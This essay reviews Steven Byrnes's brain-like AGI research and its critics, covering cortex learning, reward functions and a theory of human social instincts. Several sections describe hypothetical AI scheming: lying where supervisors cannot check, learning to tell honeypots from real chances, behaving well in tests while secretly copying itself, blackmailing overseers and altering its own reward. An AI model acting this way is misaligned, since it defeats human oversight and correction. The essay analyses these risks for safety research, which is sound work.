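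Another kind of evidence comes from an essay in Asterisk by Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that the brain trains different parts of the cortex with many specialised signals. He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types. We would expect this if Byrnes's model is right, because a general learning algorithm can reuse a few kinds of parts over a large area, whereas hundreds of separate inborn rules probably need more specialised ones. The finding is weaker evidence about the cortex, because a region with few cell types could still have a lot of inborn structure in its connections.

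Marblestone also describes animals whose brains seem to have the specialised teaching signals that the model requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor, so the reward depends on a comparison with something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a possible mate, the error signals are suppressed and it performs the song as it stands. These examples show that brains can compute complicated rewards, but they don't show that humans have hundreds of predictors of the kind Byrnes describes.

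### The case for a less empty cortex

Many researchers think evolution put more into the cortex than a learning algorithm. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker argue that people are born with mental machinery for particular problems. Byrnes expects them to reject his hypothesis, and expects the same of Joshua Tenenbaum and others who build computer models of how people think. The neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in 2019 that animals can do too much too soon after birth to have learned it all, so the genome must encode much of the wiring behind their behaviour. Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. A foal can walk within hours of birth, but the brainstem and spinal cord may be responsible, rather than the cortex.

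That reply doesn't work for inborn structure in the cortex itself. The commenter who raised the differences between regions said that researchers had found cells in the visual cortex that responded to edges at particular angles, even in animals whose eyelids had been closed since before they could see. Cortical areas also form very regular maps of the senses, even in species whose last common ancestor lived tens of millions of years ago. Edges have always been part of the visual world, so it would make sense for evolution to have prepared the cortex for them.

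Byrnes has a possible answer. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity spread across its retinas, and these could serve as artificial training data. The cortex would then have learned about edges, but from data that the genes had arranged. This saves the hypothesis but weakens the distinction between inborn knowledge and knowledge that the genes ensure every animal will learn before birth. The commenter made the related point that a growing brain has no clear moment when its starting state is complete and learning begins.

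The disagreement may matter less for AGI than for biology. Byrnes asked the commenter whether a program that does the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might be a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The commenter agreed that it might, and doubted that evolution's additions to the cortex were strictly necessary, though they probably make learning faster. A program that has to discover edges for itself would need some extra computing time.

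The consequences would be more serious if people were born with a concept of a person, or of someone else's pain, in a predictable place in the cortex. Genes could then connect a reward directly to that concept. Human motives wouldn't have to depend on the indirect route through learned predictors that Byrnes proposes, and a programmer who copied his version of the reward function would leave out part of what makes people care about each other. Inborn edge detectors show that the cortex isn't completely empty at birth, but they aren't evidence for inborn concepts of this kind.

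Byrnes's confidence in the hypothesis comes mostly from years of assuming it is true and using it to try to explain facts about the brain and behaviour. He expected this to fail quickly if the hypothesis was wrong, but he keeps finding explanations that seem elegant to him. A few specialists hold similar views, including Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, and George Ellis and Mark Solms, whose 2017 book divides the brain in nearly the same way. However, explaining known facts is easier than predicting new ones, and Byrnes is judging his own explanations.

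The model makes predictions that neuroscientists could test. If Byrnes is right, the central amygdala contains dozens of small groups of cells, each with an inborn connection to a particular reaction. One group might produce goosebumps in everyone, while the thoughts and sights that activate it would differ from person to person. A 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues found two groups of amygdala cells in mice, distinct since before birth, that respond in different circumstances and connect to different targets. That is encouraging, but Byrnes expects dozens of such groups. Marblestone, who finds the theory promising but "far from validated in its details", thinks a proper test would need very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

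## Why a brain-like AGI is expected to be dangerous by default

Whoever builds a brain-like AGI will have to write its reward function. Byrnes thinks any reward function people know how to write today would produce a "ruthless sociopath", a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever that helps it, and doesn't care whether anyone, including its own programmers, lives or dies. He argues this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), written as a conversation with a fictional optimist. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

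The optimist complains that ruthlessness is a strangely specific thing to expect of a random mind. Byrnes answers that an AI that can found companies is not a random anything, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Random actions would practically never build a company or a new science. If an AI does such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about (consequentialism), or it imitates skilled people.
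3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence will have to rely on consequentialism.
4. Consequentialist search uses any means available, unless something in the design prevents it.
5. Nobody yet knows how to design something that would.

He concludes that superintelligence will be ruthless unless somebody invents a new technique first.

Several readers doubted that there are only two explanations. One suggested retraining an AI on its own best reasoning, but Byrnes replied that the AI's mistakes would build up over many rounds. He added that if another route to superintelligence looked plausible, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. That is a weak reason to rule out a third explanation. But brain-like AGI combines RL and planning by definition, so for this kind of AI the argument depends mostly on the last two premises.

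### How search makes a mild goal ruthless

Suppose an AI's only goal is for a particular person to be happy tonight, and it estimates that cooking her favourite dinner has an 80% chance of working, inviting her friends 85%, and secretly drugging her 99%. The AI would therefore choose to drug her. A human friend would reject that plan because he also cares about other things, such as her consent, but nothing in the AI's goal counts against it. If the programmer forbids drugs, the AI looks for another plan that scores well, which may be just as bad.

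Byrnes calls these algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". He doesn't object to ruthless search in programs that play chess or design chips, and he says people who built RL agents in the 2010s routinely saw it. One program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Such cases show that RL agents exploit loopholes in a score, but the Tetris program had no opportunity to exploit people.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes explains why he doesn't expect an AGI to pick up kindness by living among kind people. If you see someone join a queue and come away with ice cream, you learn how to get ice cream, but you won't want to queue unless you already wanted ice cream. Similarly, learning what someone feels doesn't by itself make you care about them, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. Most people do have some desire to fit in with others and care about them, but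 Byrnes attributes this to innate social instincts, which a brain-like AGI would have only if a programmer put them there.

### A reward for honesty

A programmer could try to reward good conduct directly. The usual ways of doing this use what Byrnes calls a behaviorist reward function, which depends only on what the system does and what happens in the world, regardless of what it is thinking. Game scores and human ratings of answers are examples. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025) argues that such rewards will eventually make powerful RL agents scheme, meaning that they pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. Byrnes was less sure in *Self-dialogue* (February 2025), where he said he had long felt confused about the question.

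Suppose an AI manages a project and reports every week to a supervisor who wants it to be honest. After a bad week, an honest report earns a reward of 0. A false report earns +1 if she believes it and −10 if she catches the lie.

| Kind of lie | Chance she catches it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| About something she can check | 99% | 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.89 |
| About something she can't check | 1% | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.89 |

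The AI's critic would therefore come to value the second kind of lie above honesty. The supervisor meant to teach "don't lie", but "don't get caught lying" fits her rewards better. A harsher penalty helps only up to a point. If she catches 1% of these lies, the penalty has to exceed 99 to make lying less rewarding than honesty on average, and if the AI improves until she catches 0.1%, the penalty has to exceed 999.

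Byrnes argues that an AGI could learn that lying is bad except when nobody can tell, even though plain honesty is a simpler rule. RL programs already learn rules with exceptions. For example, MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

The supervisor could also set honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish the AI for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for trying to escape. The prisoner learns that those attempts were bad ideas, but he will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open. Similarly, the AI would learn to tell honeypots from real opportunities. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a check, but not as the main way to give an AI good motives.

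Byrnes tries to explain how an AI could go from something as minor as fudging a weekly report to taking over the world. He argues that a secret copy of the AI on the internet would help with almost any goal, because the copy could earn money, buy computing power, hire people or blackmail the supervisor. He thinks an AI that learned to enjoy small, undetected violations would probably like the idea of making such a copy too, much as a child who enjoys climbing frames may want to go to outer space. Parents can easily keep the child out of space, but it is much harder to stop him wanting to go. Byrnes is claiming only that the AI would want to make the copy, not that it would get the chance.

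Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised this argument in the comments, noting that rewards cover a limited period, so the AI should be motivated to seek power only if doing so brings more reward within that period. Byrnes answered that people can want things far beyond any reward they have experienced, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan.

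Shah also thought that AI assistants could help the supervisor catch misbehaviour. They would only have to be good enough that the supervised AI couldn't systematically exploit them. He accused Byrnes of treating the hostile AI as perfectly capable and the helpful ones as full of flaws. Byrnes admitted that this was a valid objection to what he had written and revised the passage, but he still doubts the plan for other reasons.

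The example partly supports Shah. With a penalty of 10, lying no longer benefits the AI on average once the supervisor catches more than one lie in eleven. But she has to catch that share of every kind of lie the AI can distinguish, including kinds that neither she nor her assistants have thought of. That makes scheming a serious risk, but Byrnes's word "doomed" seems too strong.

### When trial and error stops working

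The usual trial and error works well on weak agents. For instance, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by driving in circles while on fire, without finishing the course. A programmer who sees this can add rewards for reaching places along the course and retrain the agent.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025) describes how an AI that foresees being switched off could defeat this method. It could behave well during tests so that the programmer sees nothing to fix, while copying itself elsewhere. Byrnes compares this to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed.

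The timing of the reward adds to the problem, because an agent that plans ahead uses its critic to judge plans before the reward function has responded to their results. The reward can correct the critic after a failed chess opening, in time for the next game, but a correction after a successful escape comes too late.

Byrnes uses drug addiction to show how much the critic and the reward function can differ. An addictive drug would bring strong reward, but many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so in effect they change their own reward function to match what they want. We approve of this because here we are the agents, but a programmer would be much less happy if an AI changed the reward function she wrote for it.

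An early system might try to hide something and fail, but Byrnes expects that developers would train away the visible behaviour, think they had solved the problem and carry on. One reader objected that companies will have to learn how to make AI behave because customers won't buy unsafe AI. That should work for faults customers can see, but an AI that behaves well while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would seem safe to them.

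### What Silver, Sutton and LeCun propose

In their 2025 book chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience", the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Byrnes agrees. To keep this kind of AI useful and safe, Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts to the user. If the user asks to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a reward. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. Silver has said that an agent that upset people by making too many paperclips would notice their distress and change course, but that this still needs an enormous amount of research.

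Byrnes describes ways an agent could score well without doing what the user wanted. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to sleep, or force him to exercise while preventing him from switching it off. The satisfaction rating doesn't solve this, because the agent could force him to give a high one. Silver and Sutton's adjustable network would choose among many possible reward functions, but Byrnes thinks every option is dangerous and calls the whole set a "snake pit". He adds that their description is vague and that he may have misread it.

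*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes a more general form of the problem, which is that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will get them there. An agent rewarded for steps has no reason to treat them as a means to fitness.

A goal that covers only the next hour would give an agent less reason to seize power. Researchers at DeepMind have studied a related method called MONA, which trains an agent on short-term results and on human approval of its next step, so the agent gains nothing from a long scheme that people don't understand. Byrnes thinks this is safer but prevents the long-term planning that would make the agents so capable. Silver and Sutton want that planning, and Byrnes agrees that AGI probably needs it.

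Byrnes made the same complaint earlier about Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun's proposed system would use a world model to predict the results of its actions and choose those with the lowest cost. Designers would fix one part of the cost and the system would learn another, so its safety would depend largely on the drives built into the fixed part. Byrnes thinks that LeCun, like Silver and Sutton, writes as if we already roughly know how to choose those drives. He objects that the paper gives no code for a drive such as kindness that a capable planner couldn't satisfy in some horrible way.

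Byrnes sees no reason to avoid predicting the motives of AIs that don't exist yet. Sutton has questioned why people feel threatened by such AIs, but he readily predicts what they will be able to do. Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists, but after years of full-time work he can't offer one either.

### How much time there would be to learn

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that trial and error will keep working as a way to make AI safe. The three founded Mechanize, and critics say the company's work will destroy the world. The paper responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that people will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. Barnett and his co-founders see no sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist and AI that can take over. Microsoft, for example, would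 be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can find problems and fix them.

Byrnes expects the middle range to be short. *Foom & Doom 1* argues for "foom", a very fast rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. He reasons that the cortex's learning algorithm is fairly simple, so a small group might find it while playing with toy models. He guesses that a human-level system would then need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training, so the group wouldn't have to wait for a datacentre. It also wouldn't need a research project for each new job, because the AGI could learn to run a restaurant, for example, the way a person does.

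Byrnes says that anyone who can build one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann can almost certainly run a million copies of it, which would think faster than people and share what they learn. He expects "radical superintelligence" to follow human-level AI within one or two years at most.

This would make the debugging problem much worse. Developers would see few systems of intermediate ability, governments couldn't easily find the project by looking for large stocks of chips, and nobody would have had time to prepare. But the case for such speed is speculative. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden leap that could have come years earlier, though he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. The graphics card estimate depends on disputed opinions about what the brain computes. One reader hopes brain-like systems will learn badly before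 they learn well, which would give people some warning.

A slow rise would give people more chances to notice an AI's bad motives, at least while the AI was still poor at hiding them. But it wouldn't refute the argument for ruthlessness, because it wouldn't make those motives any better.

### People as the counterexample

People pursue goals, build companies and invent sciences, and most of them aren't ruthless. Some of Byrnes's readers disputed that last claim by pointing to wars, slavery and factory farming. He answered with a thought experiment about Alice, a retired nurse trapped by a blizzard with her dying daughter. He predicts that over 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter, even though nobody would ever know what they did.

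Byrnes agrees that consequentialism doesn't always lead to ruthlessness. He thinks evolution prevented ruthlessness in people by giving them social instincts, and that programmers don't yet know how to do the same for AI. One reader thought they might not need to know, because they could put AI under pressure similar to what people evolved under. On this view, evolution favoured people who seemed like good allies, and the easiest way to seem like one was to be one. Programmers can also watch AI more closely than people watch each other.

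Byrnes objects that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works, including kindness, so this pressure can't favour real kindness over a good imitation. He argues that people still evolved real love for their children because evolution had no way to build in a direct wish for many grandchildren, and because people don't plan well enough to make good use of such a wish.

The argument about copying seems incomplete because it leaves out the effort of working out, each time, whether cheating is safe. An honest agent saves that effort and could do better overall if safe chances to cheat are rare and the penalties are high. But a more capable AI could work this out more easily, so the advantage of honesty would probably shrink as AI improved.

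Byrnes calls the human example "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof" that a kind superintelligence is possible. Becoming a decent person might require growing up in a human body, in a human community, at human speed, which developers can't realistically arrange for an AI.

### Many motives, or one

Critics also doubt that RL would give an AI a single goal to maximise. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that people too readily assume RL produces agents that seek reward. He says this assumption led him to waste thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits came before it, which could include an interest in solving problems or a dislike of lying. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes reward-seeking more seriously, but says several other motives are at least as plausible and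 carry different risks.

Byrnes's argument can accommodate much of this. He allows, for example, that an AI trained to write scientific papers might want to write good ones, but points out that having a copy of itself on the internet would help it do that. The harder case is an AI that wants to write good papers and also dislikes deception. The discussion of *Foom & Doom 2* includes an "internal competition argument" that, as such an AI reflects on itself, its desires about the future may win out over its other desires, because they give it a reason to plan changes to its own mind. Yudkowsky expects AIs to end up caring only about outcomes, but Byrnes doesn't think they have to, which is one of the reasons he gives for being less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

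Varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is diverse enough. This makes sense because a habit may help with only a few tasks, while working out what earns reward helps with all of them. Real training may not behave like the model, but a brain-like AGI that could learn any job would meet very diverse tasks.

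Another reader suggested making the AI cautious about anything it is unsure of. The option with the highest estimated value is often overestimated, and statisticians correct for this. As a rule of thumb, the AI could subtract five standard deviations from each estimate. Suppose it values the dinner at 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the drug at 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The corrected values are 0.70 and −0.51, so it cooks dinner. This works only if the reward function includes uncertainty about whether a drugged person counts as happy. If it only reads a smile detector, there may be no uncertainty to subtract, and the programmer again has to write a better reward function.

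### Evidence from weak agents

Most of the RL agents known to have misbehaved were programs that exploited bugs in games. None of them understood that people were watching, and their developers fixed the faults easily. Barnett and colleagues say that this style of argument relies on long chains of reasoning about imaginary beings, and that its defenders can make it fit any result. By the same reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to work could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They point out that LLMs became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers kept finding and fixing problems. They wrote this before the 2026 incidents with LLM agents.

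Byrnes accepts part of this criticism. He thinks the niceness of today's LLMs is mostly real, because it comes from imitating people, and he concedes that there is no direct evidence either way about superintelligence. But in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), he still sides with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence, arguing that careful thought about its properties gives good reasons to expect it to scheme unless someone makes a breakthrough first. Most people who work on LLMs think scheming would more likely come from careless programmers, bad actors or companies racing each other.

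Byrnes's view can be partly tested. When a reader asked what would change his mind, he said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained an LLM by RL alone, starting from random weights, and the result wasn't psychopathic, though he added that feeling confused is weaker than changing his mind. Companies have little reason to try this, since imitation gives them most of an LLM's abilities much more cheaply. Researchers could run a smaller test in a simulated world by training RL agents to cooperate under supervision, then giving them chances to benefit from harming others unobserved.

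## How human social instincts might work

Byrnes thinks most people avoid ruthlessness because of their social instincts, so to make his case he needs to explain how those instincts work. He wants an explanation precise enough to write as pseudocode and consistent with both evolution and the brain's wiring. The problem has puzzled him since 2019, and he says he taught himself neuroscience largely to solve it.

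### Why a friend's sadness is hard to punish

It is fairly easy to see how genes could make sugar pleasant. Signals from the tongue reach the brainstem by much the same route in everyone, so a growing brain can connect them to a reward by a fixed rule. Recognizing a friend's sadness depends on things you learned, such as who she is, how she looks when she is unhappy and what it means to lose a job. Your cortex stored all this wherever its learning algorithm happened to put it, so signals about her sadness have no fixed route.

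Byrnes pictures the result as an enormous list of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". A hardwired circuit has to respond to the right entries, even though they differ from brain to brain. Responding to a particular region of the cortex isn't enough. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, you may feel very differently than if he says Fang does, but both thoughts involve the same regions and nearly the same concepts.

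Philosophers and AI researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes's series first discussed it in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), which gave only examples of the kind of algorithm to look for. He proposed a specific answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (November 2024).

### From a face to someone else's feelings

Byrnes's explanation starts with inborn detectors in the brainstem, like the one that makes a mouse run from a dark shape overhead. They are crude, so a detector for spiders may respond to a centipede and miss a spider that keeps still. He thinks people are also born with detectors for faces, human voices, touch and the way people walk. Any of these can switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" (member of the same species) flag. He is confident such detectors exist because practically all animals have inborn ways of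 mating, fighting or caring for young that they direct at their own species.

These detectors alone would turn on the flag only when another person was present. Byrnes thinks that one of the brain's learned predictors picks up which thoughts tend to accompany the flag, and that eventually just thinking of a friend in another country turns it on. The genes supply a training signal for the predictor, so they don't need to specify where the cortex will store the idea of a friend.

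A predictor like this could easily learn the wrong thing. Suppose you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the predictor learned from that moment, you might become nervous about Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing your attention onto the spider, so the daydream is gone before the predictor learns. He also suggests that the predictor learns little or nothing while you are only imagining things.

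Control of attention also lets the brain represent another person's feelings. Normally, the cortex's model of bodily feelings has to agree with the signals from your own body. Byrnes proposes that when the flag comes on, your brain ignores those signals for a fraction of a second. If you have just looked at Zoe, the rest of your cortex is representing Zoe, so the model of feelings shifts to a state that fits her. If she looks stressed, it represents stress. A predictor that learned to recognise this state from your own stressful moments now responds to hers. Since the flag is on, hardwired circuits can treat the response as information about another person.

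In Byrnes's example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss. One predictor learns from what you see and makes you tense whenever she approaches, regardless of her mood. Another takes its input from the model of bodily feelings and responds to how tense she seems. The Steering Subsystem can therefore register both that you dread the conversation and that Zoe is cheerful.

The second predictor has to stop learning while you attend to Zoe. Otherwise it would gradually learn not to respond to her stress, because her stress often occurs without any stress in your own body.

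Byrnes calls this process a "transient empathetic simulation", though he thinks even that name may be too grand. Your brain only has to associate Zoe with a feeling for a moment, without imagining yourself in her position. If you instead work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use that, because it has no concept of a saxophone. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly to what people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think.

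### The compassion and spite circuit

The Steering Subsystem now has a signal for how good or bad another person seems to feel. Byrnes proposes a circuit that turns this signal into reward, depending on whether you regard the person as a friend or an enemy and how much your arousal (general alertness) jumps when you notice them. He uses arousal as a measure of how much seems to be at stake.

He presents the circuit in diagrams, but a simple formula captures most of it:

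reward = *F* × *A* × *P*

*F* runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to +1 for a close friend, *A* from 0 to 1 for arousal, and *P* from −1 to +1 for how the other person seems to feel. With made-up numbers, the circuit might respond like this to three people who are equally upset:

| Who is upset | *F* | *A* | *P* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour you like | +0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.12 |
| A boss you like | +0.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.36 |
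| A rival you hate | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 | +0.36 |

You like the neighbour and the boss equally, but the boss's distress bothers you three times as much because more depends on her. You find the rival's distress pleasant. If he cheers up and *P* rises to +0.8, your reward becomes −0.36, which gives you a reason to make him unhappy.

Byrnes leaves open most of what determines *F*. He suggests that part of it is ordinary association, so someone who feeds you when you are hungry starts to feel like a friend. He also guesses that one group of neurons represents friend, another represents enemy, and each suppresses the other, as happens with hunger and fullness. If so, you could switch between liking and hating someone within a second or two, but you couldn't do both at once.

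Low arousal might explain why some people seem to lack social instincts. Byrnes suspects that one kind of sociopath has unusually low arousal. If arousal (*A* in the formula) is close to zero, every social reward is too, while hunger and pain keep their normal strength because arousal doesn't multiply them. Such people may still enjoy dominating others. Byrnes attributes that to a separate drive to be feared, which would respond to signs of fear or submission in the other person.

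### Four kinds of reward

In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, according to whether the other person feels like a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward:** your friend passes an exam, and you are happy for her. | **Approval Reward:** your friend laughs at your joke. |
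| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward:** your rival drops his lunch, and you enjoy it. | **Provocation Reward:** you tease your rival about his lunch, and enjoy seeing him lose his temper. |

The circuit responds especially strongly when someone looks you in the eye, turns to face you or walks up and says "hey". People who do these things are almost always thinking about you, so the circuit doesn't need a way to detect what they are thinking about. If they seem pleased, they are probably pleased with you. Over many such moments, you learn to want people to like you as well as to be happy.

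This could also explain why some people are compassionate but don't care much about admiration, or the reverse. A person who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want approval. Byrnes tentatively suggests that many autistic people learn compassion more than a wish to be admired, because they avoid eye contact, which they find overwhelming, and so the circuit mostly fires when nobody is thinking about them.

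He used to think people most want approval from those they admire, but he now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration and hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. That example fits both views, since a child probably admires his parents too. A boss you only mildly like is a better example, because their praise can still please you a great deal.

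Sympathy Reward can have bad effects. It makes a friend's suffering unpleasant for you. You can relieve that feeling by helping her, but also by looking away, deciding she is fine or coming to see her as unimportant. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people don't always choose one of these alternatives to helping. He thinks this is partly because they like to see themselves as compassionate, which others would admire, and partly because anxiety keeps drawing their attention back to the suffering.

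Sympathy alone would also motivate people to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, much like the AI that wanted someone to be happy and decided to drug her. Byrnes thinks people mostly reject such ideas because Approval Reward discourages them, since the friend would be furious if she found out.

### How approval could produce norms

Suppose your friends like baggy jeans. When you wear a pair, they look pleased with you, and Approval Reward makes this feel good. Eventually the learned predictors respond even when you are alone, because you can imagine your friends' reaction. Byrnes thinks this small, private reward is what people call pride. He wouldn't be surprised if some people turned their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

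The same process would work for honesty, skateboarding or anything else that friends value. It also explains why people don't adopt every norm they come across. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, since they care much more about what seventeen-year-olds think of them. Byrnes thinks rebels usually follow norms too, but take them from different people.

Wanting approval can also make people dishonest, because hiding a mistake may win as much approval as avoiding one. Byrnes expects people to feel a weak pull towards the norm even if nobody could ever find out that they broke it. You can feel nervous sitting on a box with a spider inside even if you know the box is sealed, and similarly, a secret lie can feel a little like the lies that other people caught. He doesn't claim that this feeling lasts.

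People also enforce norms, for instance by mocking a stranger's skinny jeans. Byrnes first explained this as a way for people to show their friends which side they are on. One reader objected that this motive can keep a custom going but can't start it, because someone who has never seen anyone punish dishonesty has no reason to expect that punishing it will impress people.

Byrnes answered with a story in two stages. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth argues for sushi, which threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone sees quarrels like this and learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Later, Carol wants to impress Doris, who values honesty. Carol can show that she values honesty too by getting angry at a liar.

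The reader found this plausible, but the first stage needs a rule for how a sister turns into an enemy, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked one out in detail. Much of the theory depends on *F*, the part he has explained least.

### What the evidence shows

Byrnes is less confident about the more specific parts of his theory. He considers the detectors and learned predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the role of attention, and calls the particular social circuits speculative and at best oversimplified. The latest version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its title.

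Some of the best animal evidence comes from studies of rats helping other rats. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats helped others by choosing a particular arm of a T-shaped maze. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats freed others from restraints. Byrnes reads the study as showing that they did this only for rats they felt friendly towards. If so, the helping depended on something like *F*.

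However, Byrnes thinks the results of both studies could be explained without his circuit. Happy rats might make a particular squeak, and other rats might be born liking the sound. In that case, a rat could learn to free a companion without briefly feeling some of what the companion feels. Experimenters could test this by checking whether deaf rats still help.

Byrnes has found no evidence on whether rats show flexible spite. They attack each other, but this could be a fixed reflex, which doesn't require wanting the other rat to suffer. A rat that learned to press a lever just to take food away from a rat it hated would be better evidence. Until someone looks for this, the rat studies provide evidence about only half of the circuit.

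Some evidence also suggests that arousal can change fast enough for the role Byrnes gives it. The locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the human brain, largely controls arousal, and a 2004 study by Clayton and colleagues shows activity there rising and falling within half a second. Measuring sweating would miss these changes because the skin responds too slowly.

The most direct test would be to find one of the inborn detectors, such as the one for faces, trace its outgoing connections and study each target in turn. If Byrnes is right, one of the targets is the flag. He guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour, but says he has no particular insight into its location. He is also uncertain where the visual detectors are.

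A candidate group of neurons would still need testing. It should become active when the animal expects a companion as well as when it sees one. If experimenters silenced it, the animal should stop helping others but still eat normally. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small groups of neurons, which researchers have been characterising slowly, one by one. Byrnes hopes that a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain will speed this up, and thinks it could exist within years rather than decades.

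Tests on people would be easier to arrange, but Byrnes doubts they would settle much. A reader had asked how you can admire a rival if the enemy setting turns good feelings into bad ones. Byrnes answered that this setting, *F*, can flip in the middle of a sentence, as when someone calls Genghis Khan's killings catastrophic and then admits he was a talented leader. The reader proposed testing this by using electrodes on the cheek and brow to record traces of smiling and frowning while cues switched quickly between a rival's good and bad sides. If Byrnes is right, the traces of smiling and frowning should alternate, with little overlap.

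Byrnes replied that two expressions might follow each other so quickly that they looked simultaneous, or that a third expression might resemble a mixture of the two. When the reader suggested that stage fright should increase with the number of faces looking at you, Byrnes said he could explain either a positive or a negative correlation with eye contact.

A theory that can explain either result doesn't gain support from either. The reader also complained that Byrnes seemed to add new parts to the theory with each reply, and couldn't tell whether they came from a consistent model. Byrnes agreed that much of what he had written there was early brainstorming. For now, the case for the circuit is mainly that it would solve the grounding problem and fits a lot of ordinary experience.

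### The objection from shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, a rival account that needs much less inborn machinery. Turner set out its starting point in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (July 2022). He imagines a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will form a concept of trees during training, but the programmer can't know in advance where in the network it will be, so she can't write code that reads it. Turner thinks the same problem applies to the genome and the brain. The genome can specify a detector for cute faces that connects to the eyes, but not a circuit that detects when you are thinking about death, your family or someone's higher status.

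A circuit could get around this if people formed their concept of a person in roughly the same part of the brain, because it could check there. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss the concept in someone born blind, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces. Turner once put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at 8%, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022.

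If he is right, people must come to care about each other in some other way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and your brain's reward centre responds. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke or to see your friend. After many such events, you have a "shard", an influence on your decisions that becomes active in similar situations. On this theory, human values consist of many shards that grew out of fairly simple rewards.

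Byrnes agrees with a lot of this. Shard theory draws heavily on his picture of the brain, as Turner has acknowledged. Byrnes also rejects the idea that genes wire particular neurons for the concept of death. But he wouldn't call the reward circuitry "crude", as Pope and Turner do. He guesses that it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

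The compassion and spite circuit is meant to show how genes can get indirect access to learned concepts. Turner's argument works well against a circuit that looks in a fixed place, but less well against one that trains a predictor, because the predictor learns to find the right place in each brain. Blind people are also less of a problem for Byrnes's account, since voices and touch could train the predictor without sight. Turner allowed that evolution might have found a method other than checking locations, but he considered it implausible.

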